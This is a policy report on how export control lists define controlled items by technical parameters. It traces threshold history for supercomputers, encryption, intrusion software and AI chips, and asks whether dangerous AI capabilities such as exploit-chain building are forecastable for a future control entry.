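# Export Control Lists and the Unplanned Capabilities of AI Models

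## What is an export control list, and why does it describe items by specification?

An export control list is a government's list of goods, software and technology that may not leave the country without a licence. Governments keep these lists to slow the spread of conventional arms, of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, and of the missiles that could deliver them. Many entries cover dual-use items, which have both civilian and military or weapons uses, such as machine tools, lasers, bacterial cultures and some grades of steel. The Australian Government's *Explanatory Statement* (2024) on its own list describes dual-use items as products that companies develop for commercial needs but that can also serve military ones.

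Most entries on an export control list describe an item by its technical parameters, and few name a product or maker. These parameters are measurable properties, usually with a number attached, that decide whether an item falls under the entry. For example, a rocket is listed for how far it can carry a payload of a given weight, and a steel bar for how much stress it can bear before it breaks. Engineers choose such properties when they design the item. Developers of general-purpose AI models mostly don't choose a model's dangerous abilities in advance and often discover them only after training or release, so it is unclear what number an entry for such a model should contain.

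### Four regimes and the laws that carry them out

The text of most entries comes from four groups of governments, the multilateral export control regimes. None is based on a treaty. Members agree on lists and guidelines, then apply them through their own laws.

The Nuclear Suppliers Group has 48 member governments, including China and Russia. It keeps one list of nuclear material and equipment made for nuclear use, and another of dual-use items. Members should refuse any transfer that would serve a nuclear explosive programme in a state without nuclear weapons, or that carries an unacceptable risk of diversion to such a programme, according to the guidelines that the UN's nuclear agency, the IAEA, circulated in *Communication Received from the Permanent Mission of Kazakhstan* (2019).

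The Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) covers rockets, drones and what goes into them. Its members are most restrictive about exporting Category I items, which are large complete systems and their main subsystems. They have more latitude to export Category II items, most of which have uses outside missiles, according to the MTCR.

The Australia Group deals with chemical and biological weapons. According to the *Summary of Amendments to Regulation (EU) 2021/821 for 2024* (2024), its lists include weapons precursors, human and animal pathogens, toxins, and chemical manufacturing facilities and equipment. Many entries are simply names. A chemical has a fixed structure, so its name specifies it the way a number specifies other items.

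Of the four regimes, the Wassenaar Arrangement covers the widest range of dual-use goods, from electronics and computers to sensors and marine equipment, as well as conventional arms. Security Council Resolution 1540, adopted in 2004, requires every UN member, including states outside all four regimes, to regulate transfers of goods and technology that non-state actors could use for weapons of mass destruction (Jones, *Trading Emerging Technologies*, 2021).

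A regime's decision takes legal effect only when governments write it into law. In August 2018, the Federal Register's *Revisions to the Export Administration Regulations* (2018) brought American rules into line with changes that MTCR members had agreed in Stockholm and Dublin the year before. The Federal Register's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2010 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2011) changed 53 American entries as a result of a single Wassenaar meeting in December 2010. The European Union merges the lists of all four regimes into one annex, the European Commission's *List of dual-use items referred to in Article 3 of this Regulation* (2025), which binds every member state directly. Even small edits can take a while to become law. The MTCR text of March 2024 limits the carbon in one kind of steel to 0.03% by weight, but the EU list described that carbon content only as "very low" until November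 2025, according to the *Summary of 2025 amendments to Annex I to Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2025).

In the United States, the main dual-use list is the Commerce Control List. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) maintains it and gives each entry an Export Control Classification Number. In 3A001, for example, the 3 stands for electronics, one of ten categories from nuclear materials (0) to propulsion systems and space vehicles (9). The A stands for equipment, and the other groups are test and production equipment (B), materials (C), software (D) and technology (E). The remaining digits show the type of control and distinguish one entry from another. The EU list follows the same pattern, so the steel with the new carbon ceiling is listed under materials, as 1C116. Items that fall under the American regulations but match no entry are labelled EAR99, and most of them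 need no licence for most destinations.

Whether a shipment needs a licence depends on the destination as well as the item's number. Each entry lists its reasons for control, and the exporter checks these against the destination in a table called the Commerce Country Chart. A parameter can also determine which reasons apply. In the August 2026 text of the eCFR's *The Commerce Control List* (2026), the national security and regional stability controls on shotguns apply only to those with barrels shorter than 18 inches.

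### Two entries in detail

Entry 1.A.1 of the MTCR's *Equipment, Software and Technology Annex* (2024) covers complete rocket systems that can deliver a payload of at least 500 kg to a range of at least 300 km. It includes ballistic missiles, space launchers and research rockets that meet these thresholds, regardless of the owner's purpose.

Exporters could dispute a system's range or payload, so the drafters defined how to calculate both. Range is the greatest distance the system's design allows it to travel in stable flight, with full tanks, on the trajectory that takes it furthest, in a standard atmosphere with no wind. Limits imposed by operating rules or a data link do not count. For a drone, range is the one-way distance on the most fuel-efficient flight profile. Payload is all the mass the system can carry or deliver that is not used to keep it flying. For a missile whose warhead section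 separates, payload includes the re-entry vehicle, the munitions, the decoys and the mechanisms that arm and fire the weapon.

A rocket can fly further with a lighter load, and governments take this trade-off into account when they review an export. Suppose a company advertises a rocket that carries 700 kg for 250 km. If the same rocket could carry 500 kg for 310 km, it meets the threshold of 500 kg and 300 km, even though the advertised range falls short. An MTCR handbook chapter, *Other Rocket and UAV Systems*, warns that a missile's inherent capability may differ considerably from the maker's specification, and that a drone's capability can be harder to establish than a ballistic missile's. The chapter also explains that Category II covers systems that reach 300 km only with less than 500 kg on board because chemical and biological weapons, unlike nuclear warheads, have no substantial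 minimum weight. The 500 kg line is therefore a proxy, something regulators use because it is easier to measure than the danger it stands for.

Maraging steel is a nickel-rich iron alloy with very little carbon that gets its full strength from a final heat treatment called ageing. Gas centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, need strong, light rotors because the stress in a spinning rotor's wall rises with the square of its speed. Rocket motor cases also need to be strong and light. Both regimes list the material, but with different numerical limits.

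Entry 2.C.11 of the Nuclear Suppliers Group's *NSG Part 2 Guidelines* (2023) covers maraging steel "capable of" an ultimate tensile strength of 1,950 megapascals (MPa, a unit of stress) or more at 20 °C. Pieces that measure 75 mm or less in every dimension are exempt. "Capable of" includes steel both before and after heat treatment, so a seller cannot avoid the control by shipping the steel soft for the buyer to harden.

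The MTCR entry, 6.C.8, requires much less strength, 900 MPa in the soft, annealed state or 1,500 MPa after hardening. Its drafters narrowed it by shape instead. It covers sheet, plate and tube up to 5 mm thick, and wider tubes with an inner diameter of at least 270 mm and walls up to 50 mm thick, provided the steel is usable in the rockets on the list.

An exporter can apply both entries from paperwork alone. A hypothetical steel mill, for example, has three orders, each with a data sheet that gives dimensions and strength after ageing.

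| Order | Nuclear entry 2.C.11 | Missile entry 6.C.8 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Solid round bar, 100 mm across, 2,000 MPa | Covered | Not covered: wrong shape |
| Sheet, 4 mm thick and 1 m wide, 1,700 MPa | Not covered: too weak | Covered, if usable in a listed rocket |
| 50 mm cubes, 2,000 MPa | Not covered: too small | Not covered: wrong shape |

The mill might deliver the bar at only about 1,000 MPa, but the bar's strength after ageing determines whether it is controlled, and the mill knows that figure because customers pay for it. For the bar and the sheet, the mill then checks the destination and, if necessary, applies for a licence. Officials consider matters that no data sheet covers only at that point, so the parameter serves to identify which shipments deserve this attention. Under the guidelines in the IAEA circular, officials should consider whether the stated use is appropriate for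 that buyer, whether the buyer has a record of clandestine procurement, and whether the goods might travel on to someone else.

### Four tests for a control parameter

Control by specification works for steel because metallurgists design the steel to have a particular strength, and the mill can test a sample before shipping. The steel will not exceed its rated strength while it sits in the buyer's warehouse. Strength also affects what the buyer can do with the steel, since a centrifuge made with weaker metal has a slower rotor and enriches less uranium. This report derives four tests for any control parameter from these conditions, though no export control regime has adopted them in this form.

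1. Known before transfer: the exporter and the authorities can establish the value before the item leaves.
2. Stable after transfer: the recipient cannot easily push the value up later.
3. Costly to game: nobody can slip under the line without giving up the performance that made the item worth controlling.
4. Closely tied to the danger: a weapon needs what lies above the line, and most harmless trade lies below it or outside the entry.

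Some existing entries rely on specifications that can change after a sale. One example is the entry for frequency changers, which supply the high-frequency alternating current that centrifuge motors run on. The Nuclear Suppliers Group lists those that run at 600 Hz or more and meet conditions on power and precision. But a manufacturer can use software to keep a machine below 600 Hz, and a buyer can remove the restriction. The group therefore also lists the unlocking software, and it leaves each government to decide whether a given machine meets the specification in light of its hardware and software constraints. The nuclear and missile regimes also limit updates. A supplier may send bug fixes for an item it has exported legally, but only if they do not otherwise improve the item's performance. Computers, encryption and chips have strained the lists far more.

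Most of the fine print is meant to stop people from getting around the controls. For this reason, a rocket's range is calculated with full tanks and no operating limits. The nuclear guidelines also warn governments against allowing the export of a controlled part inside an uncontrolled machine if the part is the machine's principal element and the buyer could feasibly remove it.

How well a numerical threshold identifies dangerous items depends heavily on which property the drafters choose. The nuclear list covers pulsed carbon dioxide lasers above 500 watts that fire more than 250 times a second in pulses shorter than 200 nanoseconds. Industrial cutting and welding lasers are typically more powerful, at 1 to 5 kilowatts, so a threshold based on power alone would cover them too. The list excludes them because their beams are continuous or their pulses are longer. Nobody has found a property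 that works as well for large rockets. The MTCR concedes that the technology in a space launcher is "virtually identical" to that in a ballistic missile, so the entry covers both, and licensing officers have to distinguish them case by case.

### Terms that stretch or narrow a list

Not everything that goes into a weapon can be usefully described by numbers, so drafters also describe items by purpose. The narrowest phrase in the MTCR annex is "specially designed", which covers a missile part only if it has no other function or use. "Designed or modified" is broader and covers a titanium-coated pump made for a missile, even if the pump could also move other corrosive fluids. The broadest wording, "usable in" or "capable of", covers anything suitable for the purpose, whatever it was designed for. American regulations have their own, longer definition of "specially designed", and Kolja Brockmann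 of SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, notes that states differ in how strictly they apply the concept to software.

The word "required" similarly limits controls on technology, which in this field means specific information for developing, producing or using a product, such as blueprints, formulae or training. The Wassenaar rules control only the technology required to achieve or exceed the performance levels in a list entry. For example, they might cover the precise ageing recipe that takes a steel past 1,950 MPa, but they would not cover a general metallurgy textbook.

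Under the public-domain exemption, controls do not apply to software or technology that someone has made available without restrictions on its further spread, even if it is copyrighted. Basic scientific research is also exempt, as is mass-market software that customers can buy off the shelf and install without much help. These exemptions protect science and ordinary commerce, but they also allow unrestricted publication to take an item outside the list, however dangerous its contents.

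Catch-all controls, by contrast, require a licence for unlisted items when the end use or end user is dangerous. Under the nuclear guidelines, every member should have such a control for items that "are or may be intended" for a nuclear explosive activity. How much the exporter must know varies by jurisdiction. In Belgium's Flemish and Walloon regions, according to the Official Journal of the European Union (2026), an exporter needs authorisation as soon as it has grounds for suspecting such a use. A catch-all needs no technical parameter, but it depends on somebody knowing or suspecting what the buyer intends.

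An export control list can also apply to transfers that cross no border. Under American rules, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States counts as an export to that person's country, known as a deemed export. An engineer in California may therefore need a licence to show a controlled design to a visiting foreign colleague. Permanent residents do not count as foreign persons for this purpose.

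### Basic terms for AI models

A general-purpose model is an AI model that people can use for many tasks, from translation to programming, rather than one its developer trained for a single task. The models behind ChatGPT and Claude are examples. Training adjusts a very large set of numbers, called the model weights, until the model's outputs are good. The weights are stored in one or more files, and anyone who has those files and suitable computers can run the model, copy it and train it further.

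An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download. Other developers keep the weights on their own servers and sell access over the internet, so customers can send requests and receive answers without getting the model itself. This matters for export control because a developer that provides access can watch how customers use the model, refuse some of them, and quickly cut off a whole country, but it can do none of this with a downloaded copy. SIPRI's Brockmann points out that electronic transfers are also much less visible to the authorities than shipments of goods, so enforcement has to rely on methods such as specialised audits with digital forensics.

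Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model, in units of FLOP (floating-point operations). For the language models in common use, a simple approximation is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where C is training compute, N is the number of active parameters and D is the number of training tokens. Parameters are, for this purpose, the same thing as weights. "Active" means those that the model uses on any one token, since many recent models switch on only a fraction of their weights at a time. A token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of one. The 6 comes from counting steps: about two operations per parameter for the model to process a token, a multiplication and an addition, and about four more to work out how each weight should change.

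Training a model with 100 billion active parameters on 15 trillion tokens therefore takes about 6 × 10¹¹ × 1.5 × 10¹³ = 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Doubling either the parameters or the tokens doubles the total. Developers normally settle both figures before an expensive training run, so training compute is one of the few numbers about a model that they choose in advance, much as a metallurgist chooses the strength of a steel.

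## What happened to earlier lists when technology outran their numbers?

Ordinary computers get faster every year, so any performance limit that once covered only supercomputers eventually covers office machines too. A threshold for steel can last for decades because ordinary steel hardly changes. Governments have had trouble with outdated limits on computers, encryption and AI chips. For intrusion software, they tried to avoid numerical limits altogether.

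### Computers

Supercomputers help weapons designers simulate nuclear explosions and missile flight. In the 1990s the United States decided which computers needed an export licence by their composite theoretical performance, a score in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). In 1992 the limit was 195 MTOPS. According to *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006), only a few supercomputers existed then, and American firms made almost all of them.

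From 1996 the limit varied by destination. The table shows the limit for the group of countries that included China, Russia, India and Pakistan. The figure of 85,000 comes from the *2002 Report on Foreign Policy Export Controls* (2002), and most of the others come from McLoughlin and Fergusson.

| Date of change | Limit in MTOPS |
| --- | --- |
| 1992 | 195 |
| 1994 | 1,500 |
| 1996 | 7,000 for civilian buyers, 2,000 for military ones |
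| July 1999 | 12,300 civilian, 6,500 military |
| February 2000 | 20,000 civilian |
| August 2000 | 28,000 for all buyers |
| January 2001 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 |

Officials usually justified raising a limit by pointing to what was about to go on sale. They set the limit at 28,000 MTOPS because "widespread commercial availability" made it "a realistic and enforceable control level" (Federal Register, 2000). This was just above the 26,000 MTOPS of an eight-processor machine that manufacturers expected to be widely on sale by early 2001. By 2004 a new desktop computer scored between 6,000 and 12,000 MTOPS, so many office machines would have exceeded the 1996 civilian limit.

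The limit therefore tracked sales forecasts far more closely than military usefulness. The US General Accounting Office (GAO, now the Government Accountability Office), which audits federal programmes for Congress, repeatedly criticised this. A study for the Defense and Commerce departments had identified 172 military applications that ran on computers of up to 28,000 MTOPS, but the President's report justifying the 28,000 limit discussed only 22 of them, according to GAO's *System for Controlling Exports of High Performance Computing Is Ineffective* (2000). The forecasts could also be wrong. The President justified the 190,000 limit by naming ten companies that he said would sell servers with 32 Intel Itanium processors in early 2002. When GAO contacted all ten that May, only Unisys was making one, according to GAO's *Export Controls* (2002).

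A buyer could also get past the limit without a fast computer, by linking many cheap machines into a cluster that worked on one problem. By 1999 clusters of readily available parts had reached about 70,000 MTOPS, two and a half times the limit the President set in 2000. A research centre in India had one. The score therefore failed one of the four tests, stability after transfer, because the buyer could raise it by adding machines. Analysts at Lawrence Livermore, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, warned that ignoring clusters "leads to a false sense of security".

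I would not conclude from this that the control had become worthless, and neither did everyone in government.

Los Alamos officials told GAO that a cluster was harder to operate than to build, and a Defense Department analysis concluded in October 2001 that clusters did not match stand-alone high-performance machines. GAO objected that the 190,000 limit would let countries of concern buy computers they had struggled to build themselves.

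The MTOPS score was also a poor measure of a single machine. It depended heavily on a processor's clock rate and ignored how quickly data moved between processor and memory. It also counted calculations on short numbers, which cheap multimedia processors do well and scientific simulation rarely needs. This overstated some machines' scientific ability by up to a factor of two, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006).

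That rule replaced the score with Adjusted Peak Performance, which counts only arithmetic on long (64-bit) numbers and weights it by type of processor:

APP = 0.9 × V + 0.3 × S

V is the peak speed of a computer's vector processors, which apply one instruction to a whole row of numbers at once, and S is the peak speed of its other processors. Both are in teraflops, or trillions of floating-point operations per second. The new limit was 0.75 weighted teraflops. A vector supercomputer with a peak of 2 teraflops scored 1.8 and needed a licence, while a cluster of ordinary processors with the same peak scored 0.6 and did not. The drafters had stopped trying to control ordinary clusters like this one. They chose 0.75 partly because Chinese clusters already appeared on the public list of the world's 500 fastest computers.

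GAO's auditors could not reconstruct how officials had arrived at the limit of 0.75 weighted teraflops. Of the 29 computers that the Commerce Department had licensed for export under extensive conditions since 2002, 28 no longer needed a licence, according to GAO's *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006). The Defense Department replied that many of those computers were obsolete or soon would be. The limit still became outdated under the better formula, and by late 2023 it had reached 70 weighted teraflops, 93 times the original figure.

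### Encryption

The parameter for encryption was key length. A key of n bits has 2ⁿ possible values, so each extra bit doubles the work of trying them all. In the early 1990s the United States treated most encryption as a munition but let companies export mass-market software with 40-bit keys after a quick review. Netscape therefore offered its web browser with 128-bit keys to Americans and 40-bit keys to everyone else.

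A 40-bit key has about a trillion possible values, and in 1995 the French researcher Damien Doligez found the right one for an encrypted message in eight days by borrowing time on about 120 workstations. The US government moved commercial encryption to the Commerce Control List at the end of 1996, and let companies export products with 56-bit keys if they promised to add a way for the authorities to recover the keys. In July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, broke a 56-bit key in under three days with a machine that cost less than $250,000.

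Faster computers made the weak encryption keys that could be exported useless to honest customers, just as online shopping and banking created a huge demand for strong ones. Supporters of PGP, an email encryption program, also got around the export controls by printing its source code as books, which the rules did not restrict. Volunteers in Europe then scanned the pages back into working software.

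In January 2000 the United States let companies export retail encryption products with keys of any length to most destinations after a one-time technical review. Wassenaar members dropped their own key-length limit for mass-market products later that year. The general entry still has a threshold of 56 bits for the most common kind of encryption, but nearly all modern products exceed it, so exemptions, reviews and reporting duties now mostly determine how a product is controlled. In 2015 researchers found that many websites' software still supported the weak "export-grade" keys left over from the old limits, and that attackers could trick those sites into using them.

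### Intrusion software

In 2013 Wassenaar members wrote an entry without any performance figure. Researchers had traced spyware from European companies to governments that used it against dissidents, and Britain proposed a control. The members defined intrusion software by what it does, which is to evade monitoring tools or defeat a device's protections, and also to either extract or change data or make a program run instructions from outside. The entry covered the systems that create, deliver or operate intrusion software and the technology for developing it, but not the intrusion software itself.

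Security researchers objected that the description fitted their own work. To prove that a flaw is real, a researcher often writes code that exploits it and then explains the method to the software's maker, who may be in another country. Under a broad reading, that explanation is technology for developing intrusion software. Companies that test their clients' defences also use attack tools. When BIS proposed an American version in May 2015, it received more than 260 comments, most of them critical. That autumn, Hewlett-Packard withdrew because of the legal uncertainty from a hacking contest in Japan where participants would have demonstrated new flaws in phones.

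The entry did give governments a way to restrict the companies that had prompted it. Italy, for example, revoked the spyware maker Hacking Team's general export licence in 2016. But the United States declined to implement the text and went back to Wassenaar to renegotiate it. In December 2017 members exempted technology that people exchange to disclose vulnerabilities or respond to cyber incidents, and narrowed the part on operating the software to "command and control". The amendment kept the description of function and added exemptions based on purpose, because the same code can be used to repair a system or attack it. BIS did not publish its own rule until October 2021, nearly eight years after the original entry.

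### AI chips

In October 2022 the United States returned to numerical limits, this time to restrict China's access to the chips that train AI models. A chip needed a licence if it could both exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more and perform at least 600 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, as eeNews Europe's *Nvidia hobbles A100 chip to meet US export control rules* reported. Officials multiplied trillions of operations per second by bit length, so the second limit came to 4,800.

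Nvidia, the leading designer of such chips, could avoid the control by missing just one of its conditions. Its A100 transferred data at 600 gigabytes per second. For China it offered the A800, which ran at 400 and was otherwise virtually unchanged, according to HotHardware's *NVIDIA's A800 Data Center GPU Sidesteps US Ban On Chip Exports*. A spokesperson said that buyers could not reprogram the chip to go faster. The parameter was therefore stable after export, but it was easy to design around. Nvidia made a similar version of its newer H100, the H800 (Fortune, 2023). BIS concluded that such chips could provide "nearly comparable AI model training capability".

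A year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) removed the transfer-rate condition. It also replaced the speed measure, because exporters had complained that the industry had no consistent definition of an "operation". The new measure is total processing performance:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate, in trillions per second, for multiplying two numbers and adding a third, which is one step of AI arithmetic. The formula includes a 2 because data sheets count that step as two operations. If a chip handles several bit lengths, its TPP is the highest result. Performance density is TPP divided by the area, in square millimetres, of the chip's logic circuits made with modern, non-planar transistors.

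The A800 can perform 156 trillion such steps per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 2 × 156 × 16 = 4,992. Its logic die measures 826 mm², which gives a performance density of about 6.0. The strictest part of the new entry covers data-centre chips with either a TPP of at least 4,800, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 5.92. The A800 meets both criteria, so its slower connections no longer exempt it.

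The density test addresses a version of the clustering problem, in which a buyer replaces a few large chips with many small ones that each stay under 4,800. Lowering the limit to 1,600 would have caught gaming chips and discontinued data-centre chips, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Density separates newer, more efficient designs from old ones. For gaming chips, the drafters added a non-numerical test, under which the entry covers chips below 4,800 only if they are "designed or marketed" for data centres.

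Rhodium Group's *All In* (2023) interpreted the revision as a signal to designers that special chips for China were not worth making, because the rules would catch up. Nvidia still made one, the H20, with a TPP of 2,368 and a density of about 2.9, just below a second set of limits at 2,400 and 3.2. Its memory was also faster than the H100's, which matters greatly for running a trained model. In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that the H20 needed a licence, then began to approve sales that summer.

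By January 2026 American policy had loosened and the thresholds had risen. BIS had previously presumed that it would deny licences to export the most powerful chips to China. It now reviews applications case by case for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026). The rule names two products that qualify, Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X. The data-centre company Introl calculates their TPPs as 15,832 and 20,800 in *BIS Reverses Course*, which puts the MI325X about 1% below the limit. None of these parameters stops a Chinese company from renting chips in a foreign data centre, a gap that CSET pointed out in 2023.

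### How fast a list can change

The United States could revise its chip limits after a year because it had set them alone. Wassenaar members change their list by consensus, normally at one plenary meeting each December, and each government then has to amend its own rules. Members agreed to raise the computer limit from 28,000 to 190,000 MTOPS in December 2002, and the American regulation followed a year later (Bureau of Industry and Security, *High Performance Computer Update*, 2003). They raised the limit again at the December 2009 plenary, but the President's report on the change did not reach Congress until February 2011 (Visual Compliance, *Export Controls for High Performance Computers*). The 2015 changes took about nine months, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2015 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2016). The switch to Adjusted Peak Performance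 took only four months, so the delay depends partly on priority.

A government saves time by acting alone, but it may find later agreements harder to reach. State Department officials gave GAO this warning about other controls when the United States raised its computer limit in January 2002 without waiting for the other members.

Consensus has been even harder to reach since Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022. Russia belongs to Wassenaar, so it can veto changes to a list that most other members now use against it. Members have agreed on few substantial additions since the invasion. Several governments have instead coordinated outside the regime. In September 2024 the United States added quantum computers and advanced chipmaking equipment to its own list, with easier terms for countries that adopted equivalent controls. The European Union added quantum computers to its list in November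 2025. Coordinating this way is quicker, but suppliers in countries without these controls can still sell the items freely.

### What to expect of an entry for AI models

If an entry for AI models sets a numerical threshold, developers who want to sell abroad will probably aim just below it, as Nvidia did twice. Buyers will look for ways to add performance after delivery, and ordinary products will exceed the threshold within a few years, a problem that already affects thresholds for training compute. Someone would have to revise the number at least annually, which no consensus regime has managed for long. A second parameter would help only until designers find a property that neither parameter measures.

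An entry that describes a function, such as helping a user break into computers, would go out of date more slowly. But it would also cover the models that defenders use to find and repair the same flaws. The intrusion-software entry took four years to get exemptions for that kind of work. Chipmakers and spyware companies also knew what their products could do when they applied for a licence, while AI developers may not.

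## In what sense do dangerous AI capabilities appear unplanned?

People who call an AI model's dangerous abilities "unplanned" or "emergent" may mean that the developer never trained the model for the ability, that nobody could have forecast it from smaller models, or that nobody noticed it until after release. Writers often conflate these claims, but each can be true without the others. For example, a developer might never train its next model to hack, but still correctly forecast that it will be better at hacking and measure that ability before anyone outside the company uses the model.

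A control list depends mostly on when the developer notices that a product meets an entry, because an exporter can apply for a licence only if it knows this before it ships. Whether the developer intended that result matters much less. A steel mill that reached a controlled strength by accident would still find out when it tested a sample.

The developer's purpose matters if drafters choose narrower wording. An entry for models "specially designed" for cyberattack, in the MTCR's sense of having no other function, would exclude every general-purpose model. *The LLM Mirage* (Gupta and Reddie, 2026) avoids this problem by defining AI weaponisation to include a system's "objective immediate capability" to cause harm, whatever its developer intended.

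Forecasting matters more to governments than to exporters because officials need time to write a control list entry. Training compute is also a useful parameter for such an entry only if it predicts reasonably well what the finished model can do.

### Why training loss is easier to forecast than a task score

A language model learns by predicting the next token of a text. At each position it gives every possible token a probability, and training raises the probability of the token that actually came next. The training loss measures how badly the model is doing:

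loss = −(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ

N is the number of tokens, and pᵢ is the probability that the model gave to the correct token at position i. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 10% would have a loss of 2.30. At 30% the loss would be 1.20.

As developers add compute, a model's loss falls along a smooth curve. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) note in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* that such curves hold over more than seven orders of magnitude. This is probably because the loss is an average over a huge number of varied predictions, so it hardly changes when a model suddenly learns to get the last digit of a sum right. Because the curve is smooth, a developer can fit it to a few small models and forecast the loss of a much larger one quite well.

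Customers and governments want to know whether the model can do a particular task, and are not interested in the loss for its own sake. Most tests of whether it can do the task give a point for a correct answer and nothing for a near miss. Suppose three models of increasing size answer the same multiple-choice question, and each picks the option to which it assigns the highest probability.

| Model | Probability of the right answer | Probability of the likeliest wrong answer | Loss on the right answer | Score |
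| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Small | 10% | 60% | 2.30 | 0 |
| Medium | 30% | 40% | 1.20 | 0 |
| Large | 45% | 35% | 0.80 | 1 |

Most of the improvement in loss came between the small and medium models, where the score did not change. Someone who saw only those two models' scores would have had no reason to expect the third model's score.

### The dispute over emergent abilities

The usual meaning of "emergent" in research on language models comes from Wei and colleagues, who called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could predict it by extrapolating the smaller models' scores. They collected dozens of examples from earlier work. On a test of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication, OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero until training compute reached about 2 × 10²² FLOP, then improved sharply. The scores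 of Google's LaMDA models rose in a similar way at around 10²³ FLOP.

An instructive case is Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The largest GPT-3 model did no better than guessing. Its developers suspected that the architecture was the cause and suggested training a different type of model. They had misjudged what would fix the problem, because Google later beat chance with PaLM, a model of much the same type as GPT-3 trained with roughly eight times as much compute.

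None of these tasks is dangerous, and the amount of compute needed for the same ability varied between models. In one experiment, training models to follow written instructions made models with 8 billion parameters or fewer worse at new tasks and helped only at around 10²³ FLOP. Soon afterwards another group got the same benefit from smaller models with a different architecture.

Wei and colleagues also anticipated the main objection, that a test giving credit only for an exact final answer can hide steady progress. On six of their tasks, they found that the loss on the correct answers was already improving at model sizes where scores were still close to chance. They thought the scoring method was at best part of the explanation for the jumps in scores, because scores also jumped on classification tasks with no intermediate steps to get partly right. The loss results also did not let them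 predict how large a model had to be before its score rose.

In 2023 Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo of Stanford argued that many of the jumps in models' measured abilities came from researchers' choice of scoring rule. When they re-plotted the results with continuous measures, such as the probability of the correct answer, most of the jumps became smooth curves. They still accepted that some real discontinuities might exist, according to *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025).

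Suppose a task has 20 steps, a model has the same chance p of getting each step right, and any mistake ruins the attempt. Then the model's chance of success is p²⁰.

| Reliability per step | Average steps correct out of 20 | Chance of completing the task |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 80% | 16 | 1% |
| 90% | 18 | 12% |
| 95% | 19 | 36% |
| 99% | 19.8 | 82% |

Between the second row and the last, the average number of correct steps rises by a tenth, while the success rate rises almost sevenfold. At this length, improving per-step reliability by about 3.5% doubles the success rate, as long as reliability stays below 100%. Researchers who measured individual steps would see gradual progress and could have calculated the final column in advance, while those who recorded only completed tasks would see an ability appear from almost nothing.

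Real tasks are messier than this. In one 32-step simulated attack on a company network, the later steps need longer sequences of actions and more specialist knowledge, according to TechInformed, so a model's reliability on the early steps would be too optimistic a guide to the later ones. Models can also catch their own mistakes. The security firm Irregular found that Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was good at building complete attack chains, partly because it validated each stage before starting the next (*Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*). A model that does this can finish long tasks more often than its raw error rate would suggest.

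The scoring rule does not explain every jump. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tested the argument on two large multiple-choice exams, one of them in Chinese. It tracked models at many points during training and scored them in three ways, two of which were continuous. All three showed no progress until the training loss fell below a certain level, and clear improvement after that. These results suggest that some abilities have a tipping point, though it is a level of loss rather than an amount of compute. This is encouraging for forecasters, because they can forecast the loss.

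The dispute has not ended, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still set out both positions in October 2026. The dispute matters for policy because, as Gupta and Reddie argue, the idea of sudden thresholds made it natural to draw a line at some amount of training compute and fear whatever lay beyond it.

### When the harm is all-or-nothing too

*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) surveys the debate, including whether an ability counts as emergent if it appears suddenly under one measure and gradually under another. For export control, the answer depends on how the harm happens. An attacker who completes 18 of the 20 steps needed to take over a server has usually gained little. If only the finished attack does damage, the all-or-nothing score tracks the danger, and a jump in that score is a real jump in risk even if the underlying skill improved gradually. *Why are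 LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) points out that Schaeffer and colleagues never said researchers should stop using all-or-nothing measures.

Anthropic's testers had this kind of harm in mind when they examined Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that the company announced in April 2026. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) write in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* that they were most concerned by the model's combined ability to turn software flaws into the building blocks of an attack and then join those blocks into a complete chain.

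However, the success rate of a single attempt can understate the danger when attempts are cheap. A model that completes the 20-step task 12% of the time has a more than 90% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 independent tries. In software, trying again may cost only a few dollars. Anthropic ran Mythos Preview about a thousand times to search for flaws in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The runs cost less than $20,000 in total and produced several dozen findings, including a 27-year-old flaw that lets an attacker crash the machine remotely.

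Failure is a bigger setback in a laboratory than in hacking, because a botched synthesis uses up materials and weeks of work and may attract attention. A rise from 12% to 82% would therefore probably help someone making a chemical weapon more than it would help a patient hacker, who could already have used the weaker model.

### Forecasts of task performance since 2025

Much recent work forecasts task scores in two stages. Researchers first predict a model's loss from its compute, then predict its score from the loss. The second stage is weaker. According to *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025), it usually assumes that loss and score have the same relationship at every scale, which is false when there is a tipping point.

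The method can work well in controlled conditions. *Predicting Task Performance with Context-aware Scaling Laws* (2025) added the length of the model's input to the usual formula and accurately predicted the scores of two versions of Llama 2, an open-weight model from Meta. The formula held across a thousandfold range of training compute.

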